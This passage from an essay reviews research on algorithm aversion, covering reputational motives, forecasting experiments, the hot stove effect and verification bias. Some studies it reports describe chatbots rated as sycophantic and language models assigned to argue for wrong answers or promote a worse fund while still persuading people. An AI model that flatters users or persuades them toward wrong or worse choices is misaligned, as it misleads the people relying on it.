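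Weitzner proves that the model has an equilibrium between these extremes, in which high-skilled workers report their own view and low-skilled workers override the algorithm some of the time when they disagree. With the numbers above, they do so in about 89% of disagreements. The manager then arrives at these probabilities that a worker is high-skilled:

| | Forecast was right | Forecast was wrong |
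|---|---|---|
| **Worker overrode the algorithm** | 60% | 36% |
| **Worker agreed with the algorithm** | 55% | 30% |

Whatever the outcome, the manager thinks better of a worker who contradicted the algorithm. But a low-skilled worker who disagrees with the algorithm is right only 39% of the time. These two effects cancel exactly, so he expects the same reputation, about 45%, whether he follows the algorithm or overrides it.

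The firm loses accuracy because its low-skilled workers are right 61% of the time instead of 70%. The workforce as a whole averages 70.6%, barely better than the algorithm alone, and Weitzner shows that in some cases it does worse. He also finds that workers override a less accurate algorithm more often. Contradicting it is less risky, and doing so looks more impressive because high-skilled workers do it more often.

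This motive can lead a worker to reject an algorithm that suits the firm, since a low-skilled worker overrides an algorithm that he knows is better. Showing him its record would therefore not change his behavior. His choice depends on what the manager can see. If she saw only forecasts and outcomes, he could impress her only by being right, so he would do best to copy the algorithm. A firm could also judge workers on a long record of overrides, which would show whose overrides were usually wrong. The model leaves out this possibility because it includes only one forecast.

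Some evidence supports the assumption that using an algorithm looks bad. Weitzner cites a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. But the model also assumes that workers know how skilled they are, and the experiments in Osaka and elsewhere suggest that many don't. A low-skilled worker who overrides the algorithm may simply believe he is right.

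Concern for their reputation can also lead people to follow an algorithm rather than reject it. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, give the example of an employee who defers to an algorithm's projections to avoid the consequences if they prove wrong. Workers may therefore follow an algorithm too little or too much, depending on whether their managers are more impressed by independent judgment or more inclined to punish it when it fails.

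### Reasons other than accuracy

Sunstein and Gaffe separate three situations that people call algorithm aversion. If the algorithm is known to do better, preferring a human appears to be a serious mistake. If nobody knows which is better, the preference may or may not be a mistake. If humans do better, it seems right. Even when the algorithm is known to do better, they allow that someone may have a good reason for wanting a human judge in a particular instance. They add that a decision can have drawbacks and benefits beyond its accuracy.

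One such benefit is agency, the freedom to make one's own choices. Sunstein and Gaffe's examples include finding the way without a navigation app, planning a holiday and picking individual shares. An investor who expects to earn 1% a year less on £10,000 by picking her own shares is paying £100 a year for the pleasure of choosing. If she thinks that is worth the money, the algorithm doesn't fit her goals. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, likewise treat the choice between algorithms and people as a trade-off between control and better outcomes.

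Wanting to decide for oneself is a much weaker reason to reject an algorithm when someone else bears the consequences. A doctor may value her independence as much as the investor does, but her extra errors harm her patients. Likewise, the Illinois caseworkers' freedom to judge for themselves matters little compared with a child's safety. In medicine, agency can still be a good reason when the patient wants to decide, because the risk is hers.

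Accountability is a more serious concern in public decisions. A person who is refused bail or has a child taken into care can ask a human official for reasons, and the official can reconsider. If the only reason given is a high score, the person has nobody to argue with. This is a good objection to an algorithm that decides alone and can't be questioned, but a poor one to an algorithm that advises an official, who must still give reasons and answer for the result. A formula can also be easier to examine than a person's judgment, because an auditor can change one fact in a case, run it again and compare the results.

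People also object to algorithms on grounds of fairness. An algorithm can have a low average error rate and still make most of its errors on one group, and Sunstein and Gaffe cite a study that found racial discrimination by an algorithm in tax audits. But the algorithm still has to be compared with human judgment. Sunstein and Gaffe argue that algorithms can reduce both bias and noise, the unwanted variation that gives similar cases different answers. A defendant whose bail depends on which judge is sitting that day is also treated unfairly. Unequal error rates can be measured for both algorithms and people, so an objection based on fairness can at least reflect how well the algorithm fits the task.

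They also discuss moral or emotional unease about judgment by an algorithm. Some people may want a human judge even if the algorithm were more accurate, gave its reasons and treated every group alike. They aren't mistaken about the algorithm's performance, so evidence of its performance won't resolve their objection. But if they are choosing for others, they should be willing to state how many extra errors they would accept to have a human decide. In the example of the scans, the number would be 100 in every 1,000.

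This question also helps people understand their own motives. A decision maker who says that an algorithm isn't accurate enough should be able to name a result that would change her mind. If no result would, she objects for some other reason, and discussing that reason would be better than running a trial.

### What people say and what they do

People's opinions of AI can be a poor guide to how they use it. In 2026 the polling organisation Pew found that most American adults had a negative view of AI, although they were using it more than ever (Landymore, 2026, *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*). People can also trust AI while doubting its accuracy. Investment Week's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media* (2026) reports a survey by Britain's financial regulator of people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. It found that 56% trusted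 AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, although 73% knew that AI could give inaccurate information.

In experiments at City St George's, University of London, Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 138 participants in one study and 578 in another whether they preferred advice from a human or an AI. The participants then received advice from one or the other while playing an investment game of 32 or 26 rounds, in which their choices affected their pay. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* reports that they made similar use of both, even if they preferred human advice. In November 2026 the news agency pressetext, in *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt*, reported that a new study at the university had also found that disliking AI does not reduce its influence on people's decisions.

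The gap between how people rate advisers and how much those advisers influence them also appears in moral questions. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but language models persuaded them just as much about everyday dilemmas. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a gap in the other direction. Participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic. Those who talked to a chatbot donated no differently from those who talked to a person or received no advice.

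If disliking an AI doesn't weaken its influence, it doesn't protect people from bad advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers paid to persuade had significantly less effect. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

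Stated dislike of algorithms can still do harm despite these results. Everyone in the City St George's game received advice, whichever adviser they had said they preferred. Outside the laboratory, a person who prefers humans may never consult an algorithm at all. And someone who gives an algorithm's advice the same weight as a human's is still using it too little if the algorithm is better.

Whether people only judge advice or must act on it may also matter. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect". In the investment game, by contrast, people had to act and the human had no clear advantage. An experiment could help settle this by letting half the participants choose their adviser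 and assigning one to the rest. If people who prefer humans earn less when they can choose, their dislike of AI is costing them money by keeping them from trying it.

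## How people react when they see an algorithm err

Someone who has never tried an algorithm can only guess how often it is wrong. Once she has watched it work, she will almost certainly have seen it make mistakes. If those mistakes put her off even when she would do worse without it, she will abandon good algorithms along with bad ones.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They gave the example of a driver who leaves his usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would think little of the delay if they had chosen the new route themselves, but many would stop trusting a GPS that had suggested it. The researchers tested this in five experiments, in which the algorithm was always a statistical model built from past data.

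### The five experiments

In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They used details from real students' applications, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, to predict each student's percentile in the class. The class ranking combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer and success at work two years after graduation. The researchers told participants that "thoughtful analysts" had built a model that made the same forecasts from the same information.

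The researchers then randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the right answers. A third made forecasts and saw the model's. The control group had no practice.

Next, everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten official forecasts. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1. Participants could not adjust the model's forecasts or use them for only some students. They made their own forecasts whichever option they chose.

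Study 2 showed both forecasters to all 206 participants and varied the payment rule. Studies 3a and 3b, with 410 and 1,036 people recruited online, used a more predictable task, ranking American states by number of departing airline passengers. Participants had ten practice forecasts and one official forecast worth up to $1. In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1. The model did better than the human forecasters in every study.

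| | Average bonus from the model | Average bonus from the human | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** (students) | $1.78 | $1.38 | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| **Study 2** (students) | $1.77 | $1.09 | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| **Study 3a** (states) | $0.48 | $0.31 | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| **Study 3b** (states) | $0.49 | $0.30 | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
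| **Study 4** (students) | $1.79 | $1.38 | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

In all four studies that compared them, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. *Reproducing the original findings* reanalyzes the data from Study 3b and reports the figures for that study.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| **Neither forecaster** | 145 of 267 (54%) |
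| **Only their own forecasts** | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| **Only the model's forecasts** | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| **Both** | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Overall, 57% of people who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own errors did not significantly affect people's choices.

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better in practice, but many of them still turned it down. In Study 3b, the published test statistics imply that 103 of the 230 people who saw the model do better (45%) chose it, 12 percentage points less than among people who had never seen it perform. The drop among people who saw the model do better was also significant in Studies 1 and 4, but not in Study 3a.

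Participants in Study 3b who bet on themselves gave up about 20 cents on average, or 40% of what the model would have earned them. But seeing the model's errors caused only part of this loss, because many people bet on themselves without having seen any. If everyone who bet on themselves lost 20 cents, the average loss was 8.6 cents among people who had not seen the model perform and 11.5 cents among those who had. About three quarters of the second group's loss would therefore have happened even if they had not seen the model perform.

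### Unequal loss of confidence

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 3b, confidence in the model averaged 3.75 in the control group and 3.34 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. People's confidence in themselves differed less, averaging 2.92 in the control group and 2.78 among those who had seen only their own forecasts, even though their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Vanity can't fully explain this, because people were similarly lenient toward strangers. In Study 4, people who had seen both forecasters rated the model 0.43 points lower than the control group did, but the stranger only 0.14 points lower.

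However, people also expected more of the model at first, so their expectations of it had more room to drop. The control group in Study 3b expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17, when the true figures were about 6 and 2. People who had watched the model expected it to get 15 right, and those who had made practice forecasts expected to get 8 right themselves. Experience roughly halved both expectations, but they were still far too high.

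### Whether the choice was irrational

In Study 1, participants estimated how often each forecaster would come within 5 percentiles of the truth. Each forecast that close earned a $1 bonus, so the bonuses show how often each forecaster actually did.

| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither forecaster** | 47% | 37% |
| **Only their own forecasts** | 48% | 27% |
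| **Only the model's forecasts** | 28% | 33% |
| **Both** | 37% | 32% |
| **Actual result** | 18% | 14% |

People who saw only the model's forecasts were right to think less of it, since the control group's estimate was more than twice the true figure. They had no comparable record of their own forecasts, so their opinion of their own skill stayed nearly as inflated. By their own estimates they were slightly better than the model, so it made sense to choose themselves. Their mistake was overestimating their own skill. If a model built from data on hundreds of students misses by 23 percentiles on average, the task is probably very hard and a newcomer should expect to do badly at it too, but few people seem to have drawn this conclusion.

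On average, people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own rightly judged the model to be more accurate, yet most of them still chose their own forecasts. In Study 3b, they estimated that the model missed by an average of 6.5 ranks and that they missed by 8.3. They were almost exactly right about themselves but too harsh on the model. The control group, which had seen no forecasts, came closer to the model's actual error with a guess of 5.1. Seeing the forecasts improved people's beliefs about how often the model was exactly right but worsened their beliefs about its average error.

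Some participants may have believed they were better than the model, despite the averages. Participants also gave these estimates after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Most people seem to have wanted the model to be clearly better before using it.

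The wish to decide for oneself is a weak reason for rejecting the model here, because participants made their own forecasts either way, and in Study 4 neither option was their own. A better reason is that participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who expects to learn quickly could reasonably choose her own forecasts despite a poor start. But the official forecasts came without feedback, so there was little to learn from. The average human error in Study 1 was 26.6 percentiles in the official round, about the same as the 26.7 in practice.

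### What 10 or 15 forecasts can show

Some participants had seen themselves do better than the model. In the practice round of Study 1, the model's average error was 3.5 percentiles smaller than the participants', but the gap varied from person to person, with a standard deviation of 6.1. Only about two thirds of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. In the airline studies, where the gap was larger relative to its variation, about nine in ten did.

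The usual formula for sample size shows how little 15 forecasts can establish:

forecasts needed = (2.8 × standard deviation of the gap on a single forecast / average gap)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, a participant would have needed roughly 350 practice forecasts in Study 1 and nearly 70 in Study 3b. That chance requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors. The Study 1 figure assumes a standard deviation of about 24 for a single forecast, based on the 6.1 for averages of 15 forecasts. Both figures are rough because some of the variation reflects differences in skill between participants.

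Practice was even less informative about what determined participants' pay. Over 15 forecasts in Study 1, the model would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 2.7 times on average, and a participant 2.1 times. Participants also learned the payment rule only after practice, so while practicing they didn't know which errors would affect their pay.

About a third of people in Study 1 saw themselves beat the model, and noise is therefore a fair excuse for those of them who rejected it. They should still have hesitated, because a model built from data on hundreds of students is more trustworthy than 15 lucky forecasts. People who rejected the model after seeing it win don't have this excuse, because their evidence, though also weak, favoured the model, and they had to choose one or the other.

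### Wanting to be exactly right

People may also judge forecasts by a different standard from average error. Suppose one forecaster misses by 4 every time, while another is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half. Their average errors are 4 and 5, so the steady forecaster looks better. But someone may feel the difference between a perfect forecast and a miss of 2 more strongly than the difference between misses of 10 and 12. One way to represent this is

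penalty = (size of the error)^a

where a is below 1. If a is 1/2, the penalty is the square root of the error. The steady forecaster then has an average penalty of 2 and the erratic one about 1.6, so the erratic one is preferable.

Dietvorst and Bharti's *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity* (2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. All else being equal, people preferred forecasters whose performance varied more, and they were less likely to use the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* explains that greater uncertainty lowered the algorithm's chance of a perfect forecast, as it would for any forecaster, yet people became more likely to choose their own forecasts. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average,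 because they thought they had a better chance of being exactly right.

Preferring the erratic forecaster makes sense when only near-perfect answers pay, as in a bet on the exact score of a match or a contest with a single prize. But a shop that loses £1 for every notebook it over- or under-orders would do better with the steady forecaster, losing £4 a week instead of £5. The gap is wider when large errors do disproportionate damage. If the loss equals the square of the error, it averages 16 for the steady forecaster and 50 for the erratic one.

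The payments in the 2015 experiments rewarded near-perfect answers. Study 1 paid only for forecasts within 5 percentiles. Study 3b took 15 cents off the dollar for each rank of error, so a miss of 7 ranks paid no more than a miss of 30. Participants therefore had good reason to want the best chance of a near-perfect forecast. But the model was better at those too, getting 12% of the states exactly right, compared with 4% for the participants. Every group in Study 3b also rated the model as more likely than themselves to be perfect. Among people who held this view, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. The wish to be exactly right therefore can't explain all of the aversion that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found.

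Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, tested the preference under payment rules that did not favour it. In one experiment, 502 people chose between two models after seeing nine forecasts from each. The bonus was $1.21 minus one cent times the square of the error, so large misses reduced it sharply. 87% of participants chose a model that was exactly right six times out of nine, although its large misses meant it would earn about $1.01 on average, compared with $1.07 for the other. Their choice had some basis, because the model they preferred also had the smaller average error (2.3 compared with 3.2), but they neglected the heavy penalty for large misses.

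But people will give up a chance of a perfect prediction if the other errors are large enough. In another experiment, 92% preferred a model that was always off by 1 to one that was exactly right a fifth of the time and otherwise off by 4 or 8.

In a further experiment, whose result is harder to explain away, 501 people made 20 practice forecasts and saw a model's forecasts alongside their own. For half of them, the model missed by 1 every time. For the others, it was exactly right half the time and missed by 2 the rest. The bonus fell by 10 cents for each unit of error, so either model would earn 90 cents on average. Participants then chose between using the model and using their own forecast, and 36% of those whose model always missed by 1 chose the model, compared with 51% of those whose model was sometimes perfect.

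The steady model missed by exactly 1 all 20 times, which left hardly any doubt about its average error. Participants missed by an average of 1.8 during practice, and only 11 of the 501 did better than the model. The payment rule gave no extra reward for perfection. Nearly two thirds of the people offered the steady model still relied on their own judgment, which cost them about 7 cents on average. Noisy evidence and an unusual payment rule partly excuse the choices in 2015, but not this one.

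Some people may reject an algorithm because it falls short of a target. According to another article from Chicago Booth, Dietvorst found that participants stuck with human forecasts even when they believed the algorithm would do better, if they also learned that it usually missed their performance goal. Suppose a manager wants sales forecasts within 5% of the true figure, and the algorithm's forecasts are that close in 30% of weeks while hers are in 20%. She has good reason to look for a better algorithm, but she should use this one until she finds it.

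### Replications and contrary findings

*Replication report resources* names a 2021 study by Jung and Seiter as the only published replication of Study 3b. That study found an effect similar in size to the original, a drop of about 14 percentage points. Studies that measure how much weight people give to advice, instead of making them choose one forecaster, have had more mixed results.

Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, found that after bad advice, people reduced their use of an automated adviser significantly more than their use of a human one. The researchers did not find that people generally used human advice more than automated advice. These results support the claim that people penalize algorithms more than humans for errors, but count against a general dislike of algorithms.

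Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, found no such difference. They had 87 people in Britain play the manager of a flood protection organisation, who had to forecast a river's level and stack sandbags to match. In each of ten rounds, participants made a forecast, saw advice and could then revise their forecast. Everyone saw the same numerical advice, but half were told that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from an expert. The advice was badly wrong in the first round, when anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens, and good in the other nine.

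Between the first and second rounds, the weight of advice changed by almost the same amount in the algorithm and expert groups. By the tenth round, it had risen about 0.3 more for the algorithm than for the expert.

The lack of a difference straight after the bad advice is weak evidence. The margin of error was about 0.27 either way, while the average weight was only 0.36, so the experiment could easily have missed a large drop. Leffrang and colleagues acknowledge that they might have found one with a larger sample. The recovery is more informative, but participants saw the advice in every round whether they wanted it or not, and so kept seeing that it was good. Someone who had switched the algorithm off after the first round would have learned nothing more about it.

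The screen also showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have helped people see the first error as an exception. That explanation fits *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2024), which reports that showing people the accuracy of both kinds of forecast can eliminate the effect of feedback on their choices.

The size of the errors also matters. MIT's *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) describes two experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster. Aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. People rejected the AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, not merely when it did worse than they had expected of it.

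That is the right comparison, but people can make it with the wrong figures. Participants in Study 1 who had seen only the model thought they would come within 5 percentiles a third of the time, but the true rate was about one in seven. Even a good algorithm looks poor to people who overestimate human skill this much. Study 3b fits the MIT finding less well, because participants who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own knew, on average, that the model's errors were smaller, and most still chose their own forecasts.

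### Errors by language models

Unlike a statistical model, a language model can argue for its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how people respond when a language model's advice turns out to be wrong. Participants answered two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In one experiment the adviser was either another participant or GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, and participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

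Some advisers were right on all of the first four questions, and others were right on only two. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

| | Adviser had been right four times out of four | Adviser had been right twice out of four |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model** | 90% | 55% |
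| **Human** | 51% | 45% |

Two errors reduced the language model's persuasiveness by 35 percentage points and the human advisers' by only 6. This looks like the unequal loss of confidence found in 2015, but participants also trusted the language model more to begin with. When it disagreed with them on the first question, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. Even after two errors, it was about as persuasive as a human who had made none.

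Prejudice against machines is unlikely to explain the larger drop. Participants were not told whether their adviser was a human or a language model. Nearly all of those talking to the language model guessed that it was an AI, but so did 53% of those talking to a human. The two also argued differently, and the language model's messages were about four times as long.

If anything, people gave up on the language model too slowly. An adviser that gets half of a set of two-option questions right has done no better than chance, so its record gives no reason to switch answers. Yet more than half of the participants switched, though they had been about 90% sure of their original answers. Some may have found the argument convincing in itself, but the language model's success rate was not quite significantly higher with true answers (78%) than with false ones (63%).

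In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.5, students who had seen the model get all four questions wrong still switched to its answer 61% of the time. The students were easier to persuade because they had been unsure about these questions. Jones and colleagues later used questions that participants had answered correctly and with confidence, so the model was always arguing for a wrong answer. With feedback, the model persuaded 67% of people if it had been right every time before and 21% if it had been wrong every time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

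People therefore had to learn the correct answers before the model's record affected how much they trusted it. Everyone who watched the model in the 2015 experiments saw the correct answer beside each forecast, but people who ask a language model for help often don't know the answer and may never find out. They are then more likely to rely on a poor model for too long than to abandon a good one too early. However, the models in these conversations were assigned answers to argue for. A model that makes a mistake on its own may be less persuasive, or may express doubt that alerts people to the error.

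## How leaving early hides the mistake

Someone who keeps using a poor algorithm will go on seeing its errors, as long as she learns how her decisions turn out, but if she abandons a good one, she stops seeing its successes and nothing she observes afterwards corrects her low opinion of it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

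In the running example, suppose 10,000 decision makers each start with an algorithm that has an 80% chance of being good, so that 8,000 algorithms are good and 2,000 are poor. About 192 people will see errors in all of the first three cases, 64 of them with a good algorithm and 128 with a poor one. If they can learn nothing more, all 192 are right to prefer their own judgment. But if they all leave, the 64 will never find out that they gave up a good algorithm. The almost 1,900 people still following a poor algorithm will gradually find this out from its errors.

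### A two-step calculation

The bias arises even if people remember every result and average them correctly. Suppose an option is worth exactly as much as the alternative, so its true value is 0, and each trial's result is that value plus standard normal noise. People try the option once, and try it again only if the first result was positive. Their final opinion is the average of the results they saw.

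Half of them get a positive first result, which averages about 0.8. Their second result averages 0, so their final opinion averages 0.4. The other half get a negative first result, averaging −0.8, and stop there. Over everyone,

average final opinion = ½ × 0.4 + ½ × (−0.8) = −0.2

If the second group had also tried again, their opinion would have moved halfway back to zero, and the overall average would have been exactly right. As it is, 62.5% of people end up thinking the option is worse than the alternative.

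People don't have to avoid the option completely for this to happen. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that it is enough to use it less after a bad start. If people make k trials at first, then h more if the average is positive and l more if it is negative, their final average is off by

bias = −σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With two trials at first, ten more after a good start and one more after a bad one, the bias is −0.14 and about 59% of people underrate the option. The bias grows in proportion to the noise, so it is worst where a single result shows least about an algorithm's quality.

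A decision maker can avoid this bias by fixing the number of trials in advance, because the formula gives a bias of zero when h equals l. If she instead ran more trials after a bad start than after a good one, she would tend to overrate the algorithm.

Denrell and March found that learning from experience is biased against both risky and novel options. This bias may especially affect new software, because people often get their worst results while still learning to use it. Learning more slowly, or remembering past results less reliably, reduces the bias but also makes people more likely to stick with options that really are poor.

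The decision maker's opinion of her own judgment is partly protected from this bias. After she leaves the algorithm, she makes the decisions herself, and the results can correct her opinion of her own skill, while her opinion of the algorithm stays the same. Someone who hands every decision to an algorithm has the opposite problem and may never learn that she has become the better judge.

### Why rational learners show the bias

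A rational learner is cautious about one bad result because she knows that much of it may be noise. Denrell proved that such learners' estimates are right on average, but that most of the learners still underrate an option if they try it more often after good early results.

Suppose the true values of the options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each trial adds noise of the same size. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate after one trial is half the result, and after two trials it is a third of their sum. If learners make a second trial only after a positive first one, about 58% of them will believe that their option is below average, although only half of the options are. The other 42% have estimates that are on average 1.4 times as far from zero as those of the first group, so the average estimate across all learners is still zero.

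Each learner has drawn the right conclusion from what she saw, but anyone who counts their opinions will be misled. If every department in a hospital group tried its own software in this way, most would report that theirs was worse than average. Management should therefore ask how many cases each opinion is based on. Opinions can also spread and stop other people from trying something. Denrell describes this for online reviews, where bad ones last longer because they put off customers who might have written better ones.

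Computer programs can have the same bias. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied ε-Greedy, a standard program for choosing repeatedly between options. It usually picks the option with the best average so far, but sometimes picks one at random. If one option always pays 0 and the other pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the program should have no preference, because both average 0. Yet if it picks at random less and less often without ever stopping, its probability of choosing the safe option approaches 1.

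This happens because the program gets information about the risky lever at an uneven rate. While the lever's total is above zero, the program pulls it in nearly every round, so the total changes quickly and soon falls back. Once the total is below zero, the program hardly ever pulls the lever, and the total can stay there for a very long time. If the risky lever is better, the program eventually detects this, but a person with 200 decisions left may run out first. ε-Greedy behaves this way without disliking the lever, so a person who behaves the same way need not dislike algorithms.

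Haupt and Narayanan offer two corrections. One adds a bonus to each option's average, in proportion to √(log t / N), where t is the number of rounds so far and N is how many times the program has tried the option. After 200 rounds, an option tried three times gets a bonus nearly six times as large as one tried 100 times, so the program returns to options it dismissed on little evidence. The other correction gives more weight to results from choices that were unlikely at the time. A result from an option the program had a 4% chance of choosing counts five times as much as one from an option it was certain to choose.

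There is evidence of the effect outside theory, but most of it concerns subjects other than algorithms. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online overview, describes work by Fetchenhauer and Dunning on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. People who wrongly distrust others avoid them, so they never find out they were wrong. The overview also reports that Dittmar and Duchin found that managers borrowed and invested less if they had worked at firms that went bankrupt or had other financial shocks. That finding is harder to interpret, because those managers may have learned something true about risk.

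### Learning the truth only after acting

A decision maker can also be misled while still using an algorithm, if she finds out only in some cases whether it was right. A doctor who performs a biopsy learns whether the patient has cancer, but if she decides against it, she may not find out for years, if ever. Researchers who study diagnostic tests use the term verification bias for the distortion that results when people check predictions only in the cases where they acted.

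de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, worked out mathematically what this does to someone supervising an algorithm. In their model, the algorithm is either better or worse than the doctor. She doesn't know which, but she knows how accurate each kind would be and how accurate she is herself. For each patient she forms her own view, sees the algorithm's prediction and combines the two by Bayes' rule. She performs a biopsy if the probability of cancer is high enough. Only then does she learn the truth and update her belief about the algorithm. She does what seems best for each patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the algorithm.

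Suppose a doctor correctly identifies 85% of patients with cancer (her sensitivity) and 85% of those without it (her specificity). Both figures are 90% for a better algorithm and 80% for a worse one. One patient in five has cancer, and the doctor performs a biopsy if the probability of cancer is at least 20%, which means she considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the algorithm is better, she expects it to be right 85% of the time, as often as she is. When they disagree, the two assessments cancel out and the probability of cancer is back at 20%, her threshold for a biopsy. So she follows the algorithm in every disagreement if she thinks it is probably better, and never if she thinks it is probably worse. With other numbers, there can be a range of beliefs in between where she performs a biopsy only if both recommend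 it, or whenever either does.

Each correct prediction that the doctor can check multiplies the odds that the algorithm is better by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and each error halves them. It therefore takes nearly six correct predictions to make up for one error. A better algorithm makes nine correct predictions for every error, while a worse one makes only four, so a doctor who saw all of a better algorithm's predictions would become more confident in it.

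But while she follows the algorithm, she sees only its alarms. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases with a better algorithm.

| Algorithm's prediction | Number of patients | Effect on the odds that it is better | Does the doctor find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancer, correctly** | 180 | × 1.125 | Yes |
| **Cancer, wrongly** | 80 | × 0.5 | Yes |
| **No cancer, correctly** | 720 | × 1.125 | No |
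| **No cancer, wrongly** | 20 | × 0.5 | No |

She sees 2.25 correct alarms for every false one, fewer than the six she would need, so her opinion of the algorithm falls. Most of its correct predictions are for the 720 healthy patients who avoid a biopsy because of it, and she never gets to confirm those predictions.

Once she thinks the algorithm is probably worse, she starts going by her own judgment. She now biopsies 290 of every 1,000 patients, including some for whom the algorithm advised against a biopsy. The algorithm is right in 261 of these cases and wrong in 29, which is nine to one again. Her opinion of the algorithm rises until she goes back to following it, and then her opinion starts to fall again.

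de Véricourt and Gurkan proved that with a better algorithm and a rare enough condition, this wavering never ends. With the numbers above, the doctor would follow the algorithm for only about 24% of patients in the long run. She would make about 138 errors per 1,000 patients, compared with 100 if she always followed it and 150 if she never did.

### How common the condition is

While the doctor follows the algorithm, her opinion of it depends on

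correct alarms per false alarm = (sensitivity × prevalence) / ((1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Her opinion rises if this ratio is above about 5.9 and falls if it is below. A better algorithm reaches 5.9 at a prevalence of about 40%, and above that, the doctor eventually becomes certain that it is better. A worse one reaches 5.9 at about 60%. Below that, she eventually becomes certain that it is worse.

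Above 60%, a doctor with a worse algorithm may become certain that it is better. Suppose 70% of patients have the condition, and she treats anyone whose probability of having it is at least 70%. Per 1,000 patients, the worse algorithm gives 560 correct alarms and 60 false ones, which is more than nine correct alarms for every false one. It also misses 140 patients, but she doesn't find out about them while she follows it. If she overruled it, she would treat some of the patients it had missed and see that it was right only four times for every error.

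Her eventual view of the algorithm then depends on early luck. If its first alarms are mostly correct, she may follow it for good and make 200 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 150. If a few early alarms are false, she may start to overrule it and discover that she makes fewer errors than it does. Verification bias can therefore cause over-reliance as well as under-reliance.

### Overruling is safer than switching off

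The doctor with a better algorithm keeps going back to it because she still sees its predictions while she overrules it. If she instead abandoned it as soon as she thought it was probably worse, she would never go back. In the 20% prevalence case, if she starts with an 80% chance that the algorithm is better, as in the running example, she would abandon it after 40 to 60 patients on average. She would always abandon it eventually, because she updates on the checked cases as if they were the only ones. A decision maker who saw every outcome and left when the odds fell to even would abandon at most a quarter of good algorithms.

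Outsiders could easily mistake this doctor's behaviour for prejudice. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where de Véricourt and Gurkan teach, explains that people may systematically override an algorithm without being averse to it, because the setting keeps them from learning that it is better. This doctor isn't biased against machines, so telling her that she is would not help.

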